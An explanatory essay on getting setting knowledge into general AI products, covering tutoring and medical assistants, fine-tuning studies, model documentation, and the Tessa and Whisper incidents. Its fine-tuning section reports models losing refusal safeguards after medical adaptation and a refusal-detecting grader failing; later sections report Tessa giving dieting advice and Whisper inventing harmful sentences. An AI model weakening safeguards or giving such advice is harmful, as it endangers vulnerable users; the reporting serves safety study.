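System instructions are text that the software places before every conversation. Writing them takes no programming, so the person who knows the setting can do it. In OpenAI's *Practice problem generator*, a statistics instructor describes building a chatbot for a class of public policy students by telling it in plain English to act as a friendly and patient teacher. The instructor also warns colleagues to accept that the bot will do more than they intend. A student could use it for another course's homework, no matter how many restrictions the instructor wrote.

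Good instructions can make a large difference. *Autorubric* (2026) tested an AI agent on writing reviews. The agent scored 0.17 with no special instructions, 0.47 with one vague line and 0.82 with instructions that experts had curated. Software then repeatedly revised the vague line, using the criteria the agent had failed. This raised the score to about the level reached with the experts' instructions. So experts may not have to write the instructions themselves, if someone has written good criteria for judging the result.

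Retrieval finds relevant passages in local documents and gives them to the model, as the São Paulo assistant did with its hospital's antibiotic guide. When the guide changes, the hospital can replace the passages without retraining the model. But retrieval can't supply facts that the documents leave out, such as that the pharmacy runs out of a drug at weekends.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) address this difficulty in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*. They observe that an organisation's conventions are often undocumented and hard to get people to explain, so they start from comments that reviewers have already written in the margins of drafts. Their software infers general criteria from these comments, uses the criteria to predict what the reviewers would say, and revises them where the predictions are wrong. TEIRESIAS likewise learned from a specialist's corrections instead of asking her to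 state everything in advance. However, their method can pick up only conventions that someone has broken and someone else has commented on.

An antibiotic assistant built on a model that can use tools could query the laboratory's database for current resistance figures instead of relying on a table that somebody has to update. Connecting the assistant to the database brings back the curly braces problem of Arden Syntax, since the integrator still has to know how the hospital labels its data.

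Permissions enforce limits more reliably than instructions do. An assistant instructed not to order drugs may still try to order one, but the ordering system will reject the attempt if the assistant's account has no right to place orders. By setting permissions, the hospital therefore decides whether a doctor has to act before the model's advice reaches the patient. The FDA proposed that same test for expert systems in the 1980s.

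### How further training can weaken safeguards

Model makers train general models to refuse dangerous requests and to answer some others carefully. Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the same internal numbers that produce this behaviour. A team that wants only to improve a model's answers to medical questions can therefore change how it responds to dangerous ones.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general models and further-trained versions of them on high-risk medical questions. Unsafe answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% to 61.2% in a medical version called UltraMedical, but only to 4.8% in another medical version. The effect therefore depends heavily on how a team does the further training, and calling a model "medical" does not indicate how safe it is.

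*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models for controlling a robot that looks after patients. Three families of medical models were less safe than the general models they were built on, though UltraMedical was safer. The paper points out that training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which can make it less likely to refuse. This may explain why the three families became less safe.

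The two results for UltraMedical don't necessarily conflict, because an answer to a dangerous medical question is different from a command to a robot. But a hospital that had read only one of these studies could have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own use. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about the effects of further training can change with the choice of test and grader. Some of the retrained models in that study gave incoherent answers to the safety questions, and automated graders could not judge these answers reliably.

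The grading can easily go wrong. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) found and corrected an error in software that recognised refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The software missed these phrases when a model typed a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, so it counted polite refusals as harmful answers and made one model look several times less safe than it was.

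With the error fixed, the loss of safety was modest. Paramkusham adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance. Among those that already had safety training, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and by at most 10.3 points, for a model adapted to healthcare. Mixing general safety examples into the new training data made this worse, by 9.6 points on average.

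Safety can suffer in ways unrelated to refusal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) gave models pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details. A medically trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs, compared with 6 for the original. Chance could produce that gap in so few pairs, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

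Most of this evidence concerns small models that anyone can download and modify, and the size of the effect varies enormously, but it shows that a team can't assume the original maker's safety tests still apply after it modifies a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that each released model carry a notice that its safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to modified versions, and that anyone who modifies it publish new tests. That would be demanding for a small integrator. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from Canada's National Research Council, argues that a robust estimate of safety requires several rounds of training and testing.

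### The same model with and without teachers' guidance

A school experiment shows how much adaptation can matter even when nobody retrains the model. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute maths sessions for about fifty classes. A teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems on it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades. The team assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period.

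Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot, which received the problem and a short instruction to act as a tutor. The remaining classes had a chatbot with much fuller instructions for each problem. Teachers at the school had supplied the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on responding to them. The instructions also told the model to give hints and not the answer.

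| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot with teachers' guidance | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% relative to the textbook group but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guided chatbot raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Yet students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided one thought they had done better on the exam.

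The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the team asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But its errors in reasoning had no clear effect on how students did on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" Current models are far better at school maths than GPT-4 was, so they would avoid most of the errors, but they would not stop students from asking for the answer.

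The plain chatbot is a clear example of misalignment in deployment, where a system's behavior in a setting doesn't match what the people there need. Prompt answers help in most settings, but these students needed practice finding answers themselves. Their teachers knew that, and knew which mistakes to expect.

The designers of Cognitive Tutors had written rules for such mistakes decades earlier. The Turkish teachers could describe them in ordinary prose, but they still had to do so for every problem. The experiment doesn't show which part of their guidance mattered, because it tested the solutions, the common mistakes and the ban on giving answers together.

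Teachers also have to think about their students when they prepare guidance like this. Sungu, who worked on the experiment, has since studied 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. In FutureEd's *From the Field*, he suggests some teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. If they prepared a tutor's instructions the same way, the instructions would give the model little information it didn't already have.

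### A university team at work

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a small team that tried to put specialists' knowledge into a chatbot. One of the researchers joined the team for twelve weeks in the summer of 2025 and observed it for 70.8 hours, much as Forsythe had observed the builders of expert systems.

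The team worked at a private American university. A project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The specialists were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who gave such advice every day.

The developers first hoped to record real consultations, but gave up the idea because recording might discourage lecturers from coming and would damage the trust the conversations depended on. Next they staged some consultations, but found only four participants, and the transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. They then built a simulator in which a chatbot played a lecturer with a problem and a consultant typed her advice. Eighteen specialists, paid by the hour, produced more than 130 conversations.

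This was still too little to train a model, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic conversations in the same style. They had no time to check these, so they checked only the trained model's output. Much of what the model learned about advising lecturers therefore came from text that no consultant had written or read.

The specialists found the simulator tiring. It repeated its problems, and one consultant could manage only two or three conversations at a time before looking for something more interesting. The same consultant was uneasy about giving professional "tips and tricks" to a system that might take over some of the work. Several said they would have been less willing to help a commercial company.

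The team also needed a rubric that another model would use to grade the chatbot. The developers drafted one from advice they found online, but recognised that it was too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two specialists, to improve the criteria. Some specialists kept judging the chatbot itself, which was the part they knew about. The specialists made only small edits because they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores.

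Finally, the team asked specialists to grade the chatbot's answers, but reading whole conversations and justifying each score was too tedious. The developers took over the grading because they thought the workshops had taught them roughly how a specialist would judge. They also had a model grade the answers and adjusted its instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. However, the technical lead found that the model's scores could change whenever someone added to the prompt.

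Like MYCIN's team, this team worked at the same university as its specialists and relied more on people who gave advice than on people who would receive it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik had warned that knowledge engineers sometimes came to think of themselves as experts, and the developers here were similarly confident that they could stand in for the specialists.

But MYCIN's engineers spent years learning how their specialists thought, and Shortliffe was training as a doctor himself. The chatbot's project manager admitted that "We are not experts in this domain", and the team had only a few workshops to make up for their lack of expertise. As part of the six-step loop, the specialist at Stanford kept trying the program on new cases until she found a mistake. The university's specialists largely dropped out at that stage, when they would have been most likely to notice bad advice.

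Money and time partly explain the difference, and a company with more of both might have kept its specialists involved. Szymanski and colleagues studied only one team and stopped before the chatbot went into use, so they could not say whether its advice was good. General models also make it easier to continue without specialists. MYCIN could do nothing until someone had given it rules, so the project would have stopped if a specialist had grown tired. The chatbot could write fluent teaching advice from the start, and when its specialists grew tired, another model could supply the missing conversations and grade the results.

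MYCIN's builders could also draw on real patient records, whereas the chatbot's developers had no record of a real consultation, although consultations took place in the teaching centre every day. One consultant explained that lecturers sometimes came when they were vulnerable and needed help that would not put their careers at risk. In a simulated consultation no lecturer's career was at risk, so the consultants had little reason to show how they handled such conversations.

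## What model makers, integrators and deployers each know

For most products built on general models, as for the university's teaching chatbot, the people who understand the model are not the people who understand the setting. This makes harm hard to predict, as a short calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

### An illustration of expected harm

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate how much harm an antibiotic assistant will do. It could list the situations in which doctors will use the assistant and estimate four quantities for each: how common the situation is (p), the chance that the assistant makes an error in it (e), the chance that nobody catches the error in time (m), and the cost to the patient if nobody does (c). The expected harm per use is the sum, over all the situations, of

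p × e × m × c

Suppose the assistant makes errors in 1% of common cases and 15% of rare ones. If 2% of the cases in the model maker's tests are rare, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 15%, or 1.28%. At a clinic for patients with weakened immune systems, 30% of cases are of the rare kind, so the assistant's error rate there is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 15%, or 5.2%. The maker's figure is accurate for its tests, but a clinic that relied on it would get about four times as many errors as it expected.

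An improved model might not help the clinic much. If a new version halves the errors in common cases, the error rate falls by 38% in the maker's tests, to 0.79%, but by only 7% at the clinic, to 4.85%.

The chance of catching an error can also vary with the situation. Suppose staff catch 90% of errors in common cases, where they know roughly what the answer should be, but only half of those in rare cases. They would miss about 25 errors in 10,000 uses with the maker's mix of cases, and 232 in 10,000 uses at the clinic, more than nine times as many. The maker's average error rate and the clinic's average catch rate would not show this difference. The maker and the clinic have to break down their rates using the same list of situations, and the maker may not know that some of the clinic's situations exist.

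| Quantity | Who can best estimate it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| How common each situation is | The deployer, from its records | What staff never write down |
| Chance of an error | The model maker for the model, the integrator for the finished product | Which cases the deployer will have |
| Chance that nobody catches it | The nurses, pharmacists or teachers who see the results | Which errors the model tends to make |
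| Cost of an uncaught error | The deployer and the affected person | How often such errors will happen |

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for dividing this work. An organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or ability to do something useful, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. The rule also covers an organisation that could develop the ability, so a company can't avoid a task by choosing not to investigate. This seems a fair way to assign the four estimates, but somebody still has to multiply them together, and that person needs information from everyone else.

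Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using a system may not hear about its risks. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or it may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from how several suppliers' components interact, and may then not appear until someone uses the finished system. Better documentation would mainly solve the problem of confidentiality.

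### What the deployer can learn from documents

The usual document is a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested, what it is for and where it performs poorly. Some companies publish a longer system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they made public about their main models, with one point available for each of 100 items. The average was just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but 55 of the items were new and some of the others were stricter, so much of the fall may come from the change in the test. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

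Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a hospital could not tell whether a model scored well on medical questions partly because it had already seen them. At least six companies, including Amazon and Meta, did not explain how they managed new versions of a model, so a hospital that tested an assistant in March might not have known whether it was still using the same model in June.

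The companies did better on instructions for customers, averaging 75% on safeguards for people who build on the model and 69% on rules about acceptable use. So a hospital could usually find out what it must not do with a model, but had more trouble finding out how often the model would fail. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because publishing risks could expose a company to lawsuits, whereas publishing capabilities helps it sell the model.

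The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, so they have more reason than consumers to ask about those risks. A large hospital group may therefore get better information by insisting on it. It may also receive information under contract that the index leaves out, because the index counts only public disclosures.

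Documents matter even more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without contacting the maker. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable use. The warnings were often as general as "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the model was tested or when it failed. Because that warning applies to every language model, a hospital can't use it to estimate anything in the calculation above.

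More popular models did not have more thorough cards. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained. Counting terms is a crude measure of thoroughness, since a card can mention many risks without explaining any. Still, if users were successfully demanding better safety information, popular models' cards would probably have contained more of it.

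Even the maker may know little about what went into its model. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the datasets, tests and other models behind 15 families of general models. They recorded 2,778 dependencies by hand, some nine steps back from the finished model. They found one case in Anthropic's own technical report. The company had accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements generated by Claude 3, and the new model repeated them.

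Most of those dependencies will never matter to a patient, and a long list doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The maps include only what Hong and colleagues could find, so a model from a secretive maker may look simpler than one from an open maker. But an integrator who finds a strange error may be unable to trace it to its source.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Supply Chains* why faults are harder to trace in AI products than in many ordinary ones. Further training blends a model with new data, and their effects are hard to separate afterwards, whereas a Lego brick keeps its shape when attached to another. If the maker then changes the original model, the integrator's product may behave differently in ways the integrator cannot reverse.

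Information can also become less accurate as it passes along the chain. Hopkins and colleagues considered a hiring tool that combines several companies' models. Its developer has to explain each recommendation but cannot examine the other companies' models, so it builds its explanation from the ones those companies supply. They showed that these explanations become less faithful as the chain gets longer or wider. A hospital that asks its integrator why an assistant recommended a drug could face the same problem.

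### What the model maker can learn from use

Unlike the publisher of a paper card, a maker that hosts its own model can study what people ask. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude, and Wan and colleagues describe the company as a leader in disclosing how people use its models. A maker could use such an analysis to estimate which situations are most common, and then test the model on those.

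But the people in those conversations were consumers, and a hospital's cases may be different. Many of the hospital's questions will also reach the model through an integrator's product. IBM and Writer said they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what. The index gave a company credit for admitting that it lacked some information and naming who had it, so a company could score well on openness about usage without knowing much about it.

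Privacy terms limit what a maker can learn even when the conversations pass through its own computers. A hospital that sends patients' details to a model has good reason to forbid the maker from reading or keeping them. The maker might still be allowed to count broad topics, but it couldn't learn from the label "antibiotic question" whether the patient had a weakened immune system. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the maker normally sees none of the conversations.

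The maker also rarely learns the outcome. In the eight-hospital study of the Leeds program, assistants followed up patients, but a conversation with a chatbot usually ends long before anyone knows what happened. Even if the doctor thanks the chatbot, the record doesn't show whether the patient recovered.

The records can look good even when the outcome is bad. In the Turkish school experiment, OpenAI could have read every conversation with the plain chatbot without discovering that it was harming the students' learning, because the harm showed up in the exam results, which the school had.

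Incident reports are supposed to fill this gap by telling makers and the public about harm after it happens. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations that provide general models. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Companies had some practice in reporting security incidents, but often overlooked wider harm to users. They also prioritised feedback about security over feedback about other kinds of safety.

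That priority is understandable, since a company can often confirm a security flaw on its own computers. It would need the patient's record and a doctor's opinion to confirm that an antibiotic suggestion injured someone, and someone at the hospital would first have to suspect the assistant. Partnership on AI has also noted that it is hard to establish who should track which effects after release. If the hospital expects the integrator to track them and the integrator expects the maker to, nobody may send a report.

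Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented AI incidents are rising. That could mean that AI is causing more harm per use, that more people are using it, or that people have become better at reporting incidents. A hospital can't calculate the error rate it needs from the total without also knowing how many times AI was used and roughly how many incidents went unreported.

### Why engineers placed responsibility elsewhere

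Even if a company could learn more about how customers use its software, its engineers might not think it was their job to look. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could cause harm, but they tended to think that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

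One researcher worked on a general method for improving models and could not think of any specific misuse that would concern him. Another interviewee compared his work to making a machine that makes pipes. He said he did not know how to prevent somebody else from turning a pipe into a gun barrel "because I didn't make the gun".

An engineer nearer the middle of the chain, who had assembled a translation demonstration from existing components, knew that translations could be biased. He did not take full responsibility for the components because other people had built them, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus took this as his view of how the work was organised, not as an excuse.

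Engineers lower in the chain knew more about their customers but still kept some distance from them. The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for the defence industry was glad that program managers dealt with the users. His company was changing its procedures so that he would have even less contact with users.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can build and repair separately. An engineer who uses a module needs to know what it does, but not how it works inside. This has been good practice since the 1970s, because no one could build a large system if every engineer had to understand all of it. It becomes a problem when engineers treat the people affected by the software as another module that somebody else looks after. The comparison with Lego and blended models makes this worse, since the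 parts of an AI system don't stay separate even when different teams work on them.

The wish to grow also discouraged engineers from finding out more. One interviewee knew all his current clients and was confident that none was doing harm, but he expected to lose track once the company had, say, 10,000. Another company had worked closely with a customer to build a system at the customer's site, but did not know how the customer used it after the prototype, because following up with every customer would have taken too much time.

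Some companies gave the job of describing possible harm to people who were badly placed to do it. On one team, software engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a user experience researcher regularly talked to customers. He thought his knowledge might have been useful, but the assessments were not part of his role. On another team, a contractor wrote the first model card. A hospital that reads such a card might reasonably assume that it contains the company's best knowledge of the model's risks, even if the person who knew most about customers never saw it.

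We can't tell from the interviews how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus found some of the participants through their own contacts, and all but one were men. The study also dates from 2022, before most hospitals and schools had tried a general model. Companies have since hired many more people to work on safety. But the makers of general models are in much the same position as the man with the pipe machine, except that they have far more possible uses to think about.

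The engineers' view has some merit. A person who has never seen a ward probably shouldn't decide which errors matter there, and a checklist won't give her the knowledge she lacks. Under Suchman's idea of located accountability, on which the study draws, she only has to work with people who know more. Some of the engineers wanted to do this, and one said he would like to be told where and why people used his software. Another team had removed tools that would have made it too easy to turn a program for detecting faces into one for identifying people. A determined person could still have done so, but the team had reduced the risk without knowing every customer.

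Widder and Nafus suggest letting each organisation add to a model card as the model passes along the chain. A hospital that discovered the model failing with elderly patients could then record this for the next hospital. That would be better than a card that the maker writes once. However, a hospital might hesitate to publish its own mistakes, and someone would have to check the additions.

### Whether a model can ask for what it lacks

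Perhaps a capable model could make much of this exchange unnecessary. It already has most of the domain knowledge, so it could prompt the doctor for the missing facts. If that worked, the maker would not need to know anything about the hospital in advance.

There is good evidence that missing facts cause many errors. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) concludes that some health answers may be poor because the question lacks necessary details about the patient, even if the model has the relevant medical knowledge. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a model from Alibaba's Qwen family answered medical questions without being able to ask for more information. It scored 0.91 on one measure with the full patient information and 0.69 with only part of it. *MedClarify* (2026) found that missing information could raise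 the diagnostic error rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, and presents an AI agent that asks follow-up questions to reduce these errors.

MYCIN used its rules to determine which facts to request. A general model has no such rules, so it has to detect that a fact is missing and assess whether that fact would change its advice, but it can produce a fluent answer without doing either.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the patient's first visit to the choice of long-term treatment. A model started each round with a short description and could request further information, such as a test result, one item at a time. It then had to give a diagnosis and recommend treatment.

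The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, where several requested just one or two items. They often left out genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment. Models that gathered more information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). This doesn't prove that requesting more would have raised a particular model's score, because a better model may be better at both requesting information and using it.

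The problem was hard to see in the models' explanations. Among the 17 models whose full reasoning the team could read, 91% of the samples met a standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. A doctor who read a sensible argument for a treatment would have had to notice that the model's response included no request for the genetic test. A persuasive explanation can raise the chance, used in the earlier calculation, that nobody catches the error.

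Newer models did better in this test, and the most recent ones dated from early 2026, so current models may ask for more information. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight wrong or incomplete first diagnoses by the last round, while one of the Qwen models corrected one of 14. The cases were also unusually hard, so the results don't show that models cannot learn to ask.

A later study found that models still differ greatly in when they ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on 50 invented cases, each presented with 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence. At each stage, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a doctor, without being told how much evidence remained. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same action.

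Qwen requested more evidence in 80% of cases when it had only a quarter of the evidence, which seems sensible, but it also did so in half the cases when it had all the evidence. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. An integrator who replaced one model with the other would change how often the product requested more evidence from the doctor, perhaps without intending to.

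Yang and Wu then checked whether Qwen asked useful questions by comparing the fact it chose with one picked at random from the same case. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing its chosen fact, compared with 57% after the random one. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and the chosen facts did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses. So asking may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate. They tested this only with Qwen, a fairly small model, and allowed it one question, so a stronger model with more questions might do much better.

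These experiments concern facts about a patient, and every answer was already in a file. Facts about a hospital are harder to get by asking. An antibiotic assistant would have to ask when its resistance table was last updated to find out that the table is two years old, and the junior doctor using the assistant at night probably wouldn't know. She might also start ignoring its questions if it asked the same ones about every patient, just as few doctors wanted to spend half an hour answering MYCIN's.

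An integrator could avoid some of this by asking the hospital's pharmacists and laboratory staff the questions about the hospital once, before anyone used the assistant, and again when something changed. A general model might be very good at drafting those questions, but the integrator would still have to find the right people and give them time to answer.

### What only staff, patients and pupils know

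Some people whom no one in the chain normally consults have useful knowledge. A nurse may know that the night pharmacist covers two hospitals and doesn't check prescriptions until morning. The hospital's management may correctly believe that a pharmacist checks every prescription, but an error made at midnight could harm a patient during the eight hours before the check. Management's estimate of how many errors staff catch could therefore be right on average but wrong at night.

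A patient may know that she stopped taking a drug that is still on her record, or that she can't get to a pharmacy before Monday. Either fact could make good advice harmful. She also knows about harm from an error that the hospital may not record, such as weeks without work. But if only the doctor uses the assistant, the patient may not know there is anything to correct.

A teacher can often tell that a quiet class is lost, and a pupil knows whether he worked out an answer or copied it. Their knowledge has limits too. The Turkish students misjudged how much they had learned, so a school also needs an exam that pupils take without the chatbot.

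A supplier sometimes learns by accident whom its software would affect. One engineer whom Widder and Nafus interviewed worked for a company that used cameras to automate quality control. A client asked for what it called "object tracking". When she watched the client's videos, she saw garment workers who were there from six in the morning until nine at night. The software would have reported a worker who took a short break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. She may have been the only person on the team to watch the videos, and a colleague who had read only the client's description would have had no reason to object.

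Widder and Nafus describe a project that deliberately involved such people. A researcher called Gray worked with community health workers in North Carolina who were trying to make vaccine access fairer for Black and Latino residents. The group met weekly for 19 months, and less often for another six, to create a form for taking patients' details. Gray acknowledged that computer scientists would usually consider this a waste of engineering time, since ready-made forms already existed. A model maker could not do the same for every clinic that uses its model, but a clinic can talk to its own nurses and patients.

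## Harms that followed when knowledge of the setting was missing

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, shut down its chatbot, Tessa, because it had been giving users advice on losing weight. Psychologists had written and tested an earlier version that could send only prepared replies. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, which composed new replies. Few other cases allow a comparison of the same chatbot before and after such a change, although the comparison is less straightforward than it first appears.

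### Tessa as clinicians wrote it

Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they turned an existing online course into a chatbot called Tessa. It led users through eight conversations on subjects such as healthy eating, exercise and critical comments about their bodies. The team designed it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. If a woman already seemed to have one, the team's screening survey directed her to information about treatment.

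Tessa's scripts sometimes praised users for harmful answers. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and when one said it was when she was underweight, Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. Another user gave "Don't eat" as her healthy eating goal, and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The psychologists had written these encouraging replies without foreseeing every message users might send.

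They found these exchanges by reading the transcripts. From December 2019 to May 2020, seven members of the team divided up each month's conversations, and each spent up to two hours on their share. They covered more than 52,000 comments from 2,409 users in at most 60 hours, plus eight one-hour meetings. They could rewrite most replies without waiting for an engineer. They made the reply about the eating goal more neutral, but acknowledged that it still didn't address the user's plan not to eat. In 26,305 lines of comments from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found only a few minor errors.

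MYCIN's specialists also found bad answers and corrected the rules behind them, but Tessa's clinicians had the advantage of reading real users' conversations. The clinicians did not check how closely they agreed on what counted as a problem, so the low number of errors at the end depends on their own judgement. The programme does seem to have helped people, as *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that it reduced concerns about weight and shape among at-risk American women.

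Chan and colleagues recommended that teams keep reading transcripts even after they consider a chatbot finished, because a later change could introduce new problems.

### Tessa after the upgrade

Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, upgraded its system in 2022. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the upgrade included a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive replied that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

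In the spring of 2023 NEDA was also closing a helpline it had run for more than 20 years and promoting the chatbot Tessa to people struggling with eating disorders. It later described these as separate decisions. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered resources on healthy eating and then tips on losing weight, including a daily calorie limit. Maxwell publicised the conversation and sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within a day.

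Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on losing weight fuels an eating disorder. Any specialist would have had this domain knowledge. The contextual knowledge was that many of Tessa's users might have such a disorder, and NEDA was best placed to know this. If Cass changed Tessa without telling NEDA, the people with this knowledge had no reason to test it again. If the contract did cover the change, they had a reason to retest but seem to have overlooked it.

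NEDA had also changed Tessa's purpose. The psychologists had built it to prevent eating disorders, but by 2023 people who already had one were turning to it. The scripted version would also have been a poor substitute for a helpline, but it would probably have answered Maxwell's question by admitting it had no good answer and returning to its script, which is unhelpful but much safer than giving her a diet plan.

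One earlier warning came in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders organisation complained that Tessa had encouraged her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones. Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public that this reply came from the prepared scripts, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original project, denied that her team had written it. An engineer on the MYCIN project could have settled a dispute over where a bad answer came from by displaying the rule behind it.

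*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the original Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge whether a user's comment was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues themselves called it a hybrid. A bigger problem in comparing the original with the generative version is that Chan and colleagues gave examples of harmful replies without counting them, and the public evidence about the generative version comes mainly from a few testers. The generative version may have given harmful advice more often, but these sources can't establish that.

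The early errors and the dieting advice differ more clearly in how people found them. Clinicians found the early errors by reading transcripts every month. It isn't clear whether anyone was still doing so in 2023, when someone outside both organisations found the dieting advice in a single conversation. Michigan Public did not report that the advice had made any user ill. But people with eating disorders lost the chatbot soon after learning that they would lose the helpline, which tens of thousands of them had contacted each year.

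### Invented sentences in medical notes

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a general model for turning speech into text. Other companies can download it and build it into their own products, including tools that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Whisper sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 clips from recorded research interviews in the spring of 2023. The clips averaged ten seconds, and many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. In one clip, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The team judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or made up details about someone's health.

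Made-up text appeared in 1.7% of Whisper's transcripts of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers. This is probably because Whisper tends to produce made-up text when nobody is talking, and silence or background noise made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the other speakers.

A speech therapist could have told a developer that many stroke patients take long pauses between words. Doctors also stop talking while they listen to a patient's chest. A company that tested its product only on fluent conversation would have underestimated the problem in a hospital.

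Still, missing knowledge of the setting explains less here than it does for Tessa. An invented sentence is wrong in any setting, and OpenAI could make Whisper invent fewer of them without knowing anything about hospitals. It seems to have done so, because by December 2023 only 12 of the 187 clips that had led it to invent text still did. But the flaw remains. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the larger versions produced text for 87% of recordings that contained no speech, and that adjusting the model's internal signals cut this to 27%. These recordings are an extreme test, since people talk through most of a consultation.

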